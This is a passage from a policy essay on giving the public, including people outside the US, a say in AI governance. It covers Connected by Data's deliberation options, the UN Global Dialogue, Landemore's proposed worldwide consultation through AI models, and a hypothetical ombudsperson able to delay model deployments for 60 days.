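In September 2024, Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, published five options for global deliberation on AI. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies outlines them for an audience in Washington.

| Option | What happens | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels meet before a summit or scientific report and send delegates | Summit organisers and scientists |
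| Global assembly | People chosen by lot write a report, while others hold their own community assemblies | Policymakers and the wider public |
| Distributed dialogue | Partners run local discussions on a common plan | Local institutions, and readers of a global report |
| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people join through online platforms | Companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | Experts pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI | Depends on the question |

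Only collective intelligence names industry as a recipient, and none of the five names an American agency. Organisers could send any of the reports to the Commerce Department, but the department would have no duty to read it.

Connected by Data and its partners have since made proposals to the United Nations, whose Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before the meeting, Davies (2026) asked the organisers, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, to identify questions that need public deliberation, invite assemblies around the world to discuss them, and hear the results at the next Dialogue in 2027. Davies also asked for somebody to track how public input had shaped the discussions.

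The main demand of a white paper published on the opening day, as Davies summarises it in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, is that leaders create "docking points" where official bodies hear and consider evidence from public deliberation. The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly used the same metaphor, and one of them, Rich Wilson, co-wrote the white paper. They had failed to connect their assembly to a climate summit that had made no provision for it, and they now want that provision made first, which seems the right lesson.

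Their most encouraging precedent is a small one from 2025, when the British education department commissioned classroom discussions of AI in which more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. Davies reports that the results led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The department had asked the question, had the power to act on the answer, and governed the students' schools. An assembly of Kenyans that writes to the US government has none of these advantages.

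The white paper got a hearing at the Dialogue but no formal role. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes the paper's launch at an official side event, a breakfast roundtable. A workshop followed on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of convergence that the co-chairs observed: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and the need for cooperation. The last includes "multistakeholder engagement", a phrase that usually refers to organisations rather than people chosen by lot.

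Even organisations found it hard to speak with governments. Five civil society coalitions complained in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that opportunities for direct engagement were limited. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants at the next day's meetings wanted more openness about how their input shapes outcomes. The citizens' track aims to support hundreds of community assemblies before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Some weeks after Geneva, Connected by Data reported that the next steps had no dedicated budget.

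A docking point at the Dialogue would also lead to a body that makes no decisions. The United Nations describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. Campaign groups can take part alongside governments, so one could repeat the nurse's views there, but no American official would have to answer. A body with more power would likely face American opposition. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

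### Landemore's worldwide consultation

The political theorist Hélène Landemore would start with the companies, because they can already reach a billion people. In August 2026, she proposed a three-tier consultation in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, with each tier slower and deeper than the one before.

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. Within months, the models combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, with results for each region.
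2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the reasons that the models supplied.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then ratifies, amends or replaces the text.

Landemore wants a fast first tier because there may be no time for anything better, and accepts that its legitimacy would be limited. The users of a few chatbots don't represent all of humanity, and the models would add biases of their own. An investigation by *The Economist*, which Landemore cites, compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Having several models debate one another would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all.

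Landemore answers that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of starting again. But those constitutions bound the men who wrote them, so women who won the vote gained a share in real power. The global text would have only persuasive force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the Declaration, but campaigners cite it and governments that ignore it harm their reputations.

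A consultation designed for people who may have only a few years would rely on a kind of authority that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took decades to acquire. Governments adopted the Declaration in 1948. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which turned much of it into binding law, took effect in 1976. The United States joined the Covenant in 1992, but declared that American courts could not enforce its main articles directly.

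Landemore expects pressure to come sooner from other countries, which could shut a government out of joint safety research or deny it favourable chip supplies if it refused to take part. That would worry most governments, but it would worry the United States less, because American companies design most of the advanced chips and do much of the research.

Landemore's first tier could have more effect inside a company than the other proposals, because the company that ran it could rewrite its own model's rules the next month. Landemore asks Anthropic's chief executive to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the people it affects. If he agreed, the nurse might get a rule about admitting uncertainty over doses, but the analyst in Seoul would get nothing enforceable, because her complaint is about an order from Washington.

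### A design that can delay

None of these plans combines public judgment with access to secrets and the power to delay action. A hypothetical design shows how much this combination would achieve. Congress would create it by statute, and the leading AI companies would also agree to it in contracts with several allied governments.

- An assembly of 150 people, chosen by lot from around the world with 30 places for Americans, meets for eight weeks each year. It writes standing instructions, for example on who should get a dangerous model first and how much warning others need.
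- An advocate with a security clearance reads the test results and intelligence behind each major deployment, and argues for outsiders on the basis of those instructions.
- An ombudsperson hears both sides and can delay the deployment once, for up to 60 days. She publishes as much of her reasoning as secrecy allows. After that, the company or department may go ahead.

The advocate would know better what to ask for than the special advocate in the American data court, who can barely communicate with her client. At the 2021 Global Assembly's cost of $10,000 a member, each assembly would cost $1.5 million. Staff and offices might add $4.5 million a year. An endowment of $150 million, about half of what Meta has given its board, would cover the $6 million total by paying out 4% a year.

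If a company planned to release a model that finds software flaws, the Seoul analyst's agency could use the 60 days to repair Korean networks before attackers got hold of the model. The design would not have helped her in June, because the order withdrew a model instead of deploying one. Extending the power to withdrawals would be risky, since it could keep a hacking tool running for two months after a theft. A shorter notice period for public agencies with good security records would be easier to defend.

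**A secret jump in capability.** Suppose a company trains a model far better than its last one and uses it only in its own research. Because the company hasn't released the model, the 60 days never begin, and the advocate may not know that the model exists. The statute would have to treat heavy internal use as a deployment and require a report within, say, five days of a model's passing certain tests. The company would run those tests itself, so the rule would depend on inspectors or on employees willing to report violations. Officials would also point out that if a foreign rival is 90 days behind, a 60-day delay uses up two-thirds of the lead.

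No government would wait 60 days to use a weapon in a war that had already begun. The statute would need an exception for military emergencies, perhaps a written waiver that lasts 14 days and that the advocate sees within 24 hours. Exceptions of this kind tend to grow. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end unauthorised hostilities, with up to 30 more for withdrawal. In 2011, when the 60 days ran out during the bombing of Libya, the Obama administration argued that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". Once fighting started, the design would do very little for a family near a target. The advocate could help them most in peacetime, by challenging the rules for choosing targets before anyone used them.

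If an executive order creates the ombudsperson's office, a new president could abolish it on inauguration day. A statute would keep the office in existence, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the ombudsperson and leave the post empty, much as dismissals left the privacy board without a quorum. Congress could discourage this by barring covered deployments until someone fills the post. If the allied governments choose an ombudsperson for the companies under the contracts, the president cannot dismiss her, although he can still order a company to ignore her.

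**A conflict with profit.** Suppose a new model would bring in $20 million a day. A 60-day delay would postpone $1.2 billion in revenue, so a fine of $100 million, equal to five days' sales, would not deter the company from going ahead. The penalty would have to rise with each day's revenue. The company would also have a strong reason to call a new model an update, so the statute should define a deployment by what the model can do. With those two changes, the design would probably work better against commercial pressure than against any of the other three.

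### The objection from American voters

Many Americans would object to the whole idea, and not only out of selfishness.

1. American officials get their power from American voters, who can remove them.
2. The ombudsperson could delay what those officials decide.
3. American voters would not choose her and could not remove her.
4. So the delay would take away some of the control that elections are supposed to give them.

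Such a delay could seriously harm Americans. If a model that repairs software arrives 60 days late and criminals shut down a hospital in Ohio in the meantime, American patients suffer, while the outsiders who asked for the delay lose nothing.

The third premise is only partly true, because Congress would create the office and could abolish it. Americans would keep final control, as they do over the data review court, which can order an American intelligence agency to delete a Dutch journalist's messages. A 60-day delay would also leave the final decision to officials whom voters can punish, so the objection is much stronger against a permanent veto.

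A deeper reply is that voters cannot give officials a right they do not have themselves. A lawyer owes loyalty to her client but may not commit fraud for him. Likewise, an official's duty to Americans does not permit him to be careless about killing people abroad, so a procedure that makes him check first does not take away any right that voters could have given him.

This reply applies to some decisions far better than others. Keeping a useful tool at home does not clearly wrong anyone, so the argument supports little more than fair warning to Koreans about their access to Mythos 5. The argument is strongest for people whom American weapons might hit, but the armed forces are the part of the government least likely to accept a delay.

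### What makes a promise hold

A company or government is more likely to keep a promise when it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, and that loss depends partly on whether anyone finds out. Suppose a company would save $30 million by withdrawing a model from Kenya without the promised notice, but would lose $50 million in contracts across Africa if customers learned of it. The company has a reason to break its promise if the chance of discovery is 20%, because the expected loss is only $10 million, but at 80% the expected loss is $40 million and it has a reason to keep it. Publicity therefore works best alongside some other penalty. The 2018 protests at Google won a pledge on weapons partly because the company needed the employees who were protesting, and nothing comparable protected the pledge in 2025.

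Restricting market access is the most practical way to penalise companies. Under the EU's AI law, the provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for violations, and few companies want to give up European customers. But companies can also threaten to withhold their products, as Meta did in 2024 when it said it would keep a new model out of the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. A company can leave Kenya more easily than Europe, so Kenya's health ministry would do better to buy jointly with its neighbours and put the same notice period in every contract.

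Supply chains give a few countries power over the US government as well as over companies. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Korean threat to cut off memory supplies completely would be hard to believe, because it would badly hurt Korea's own economy. Korea could more plausibly offer, for example, a long-term supply agreement in return for a guarantee that its public agencies get 30 days' notice before they lose access to a model.

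Military use is the hardest to influence because the armed forces have no customers abroad to lose, but they do need allies' bases, airspace and intelligence. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, and the invasion went ahead that month by other routes. The refusal came during a crisis, too late to change the decision to invade. An ally could instead make the use of its bases conditional, years in advance, on letting an advocate with a security clearance examine the rules for AI targeting. That is a much smaller demand, and the US might accept it.
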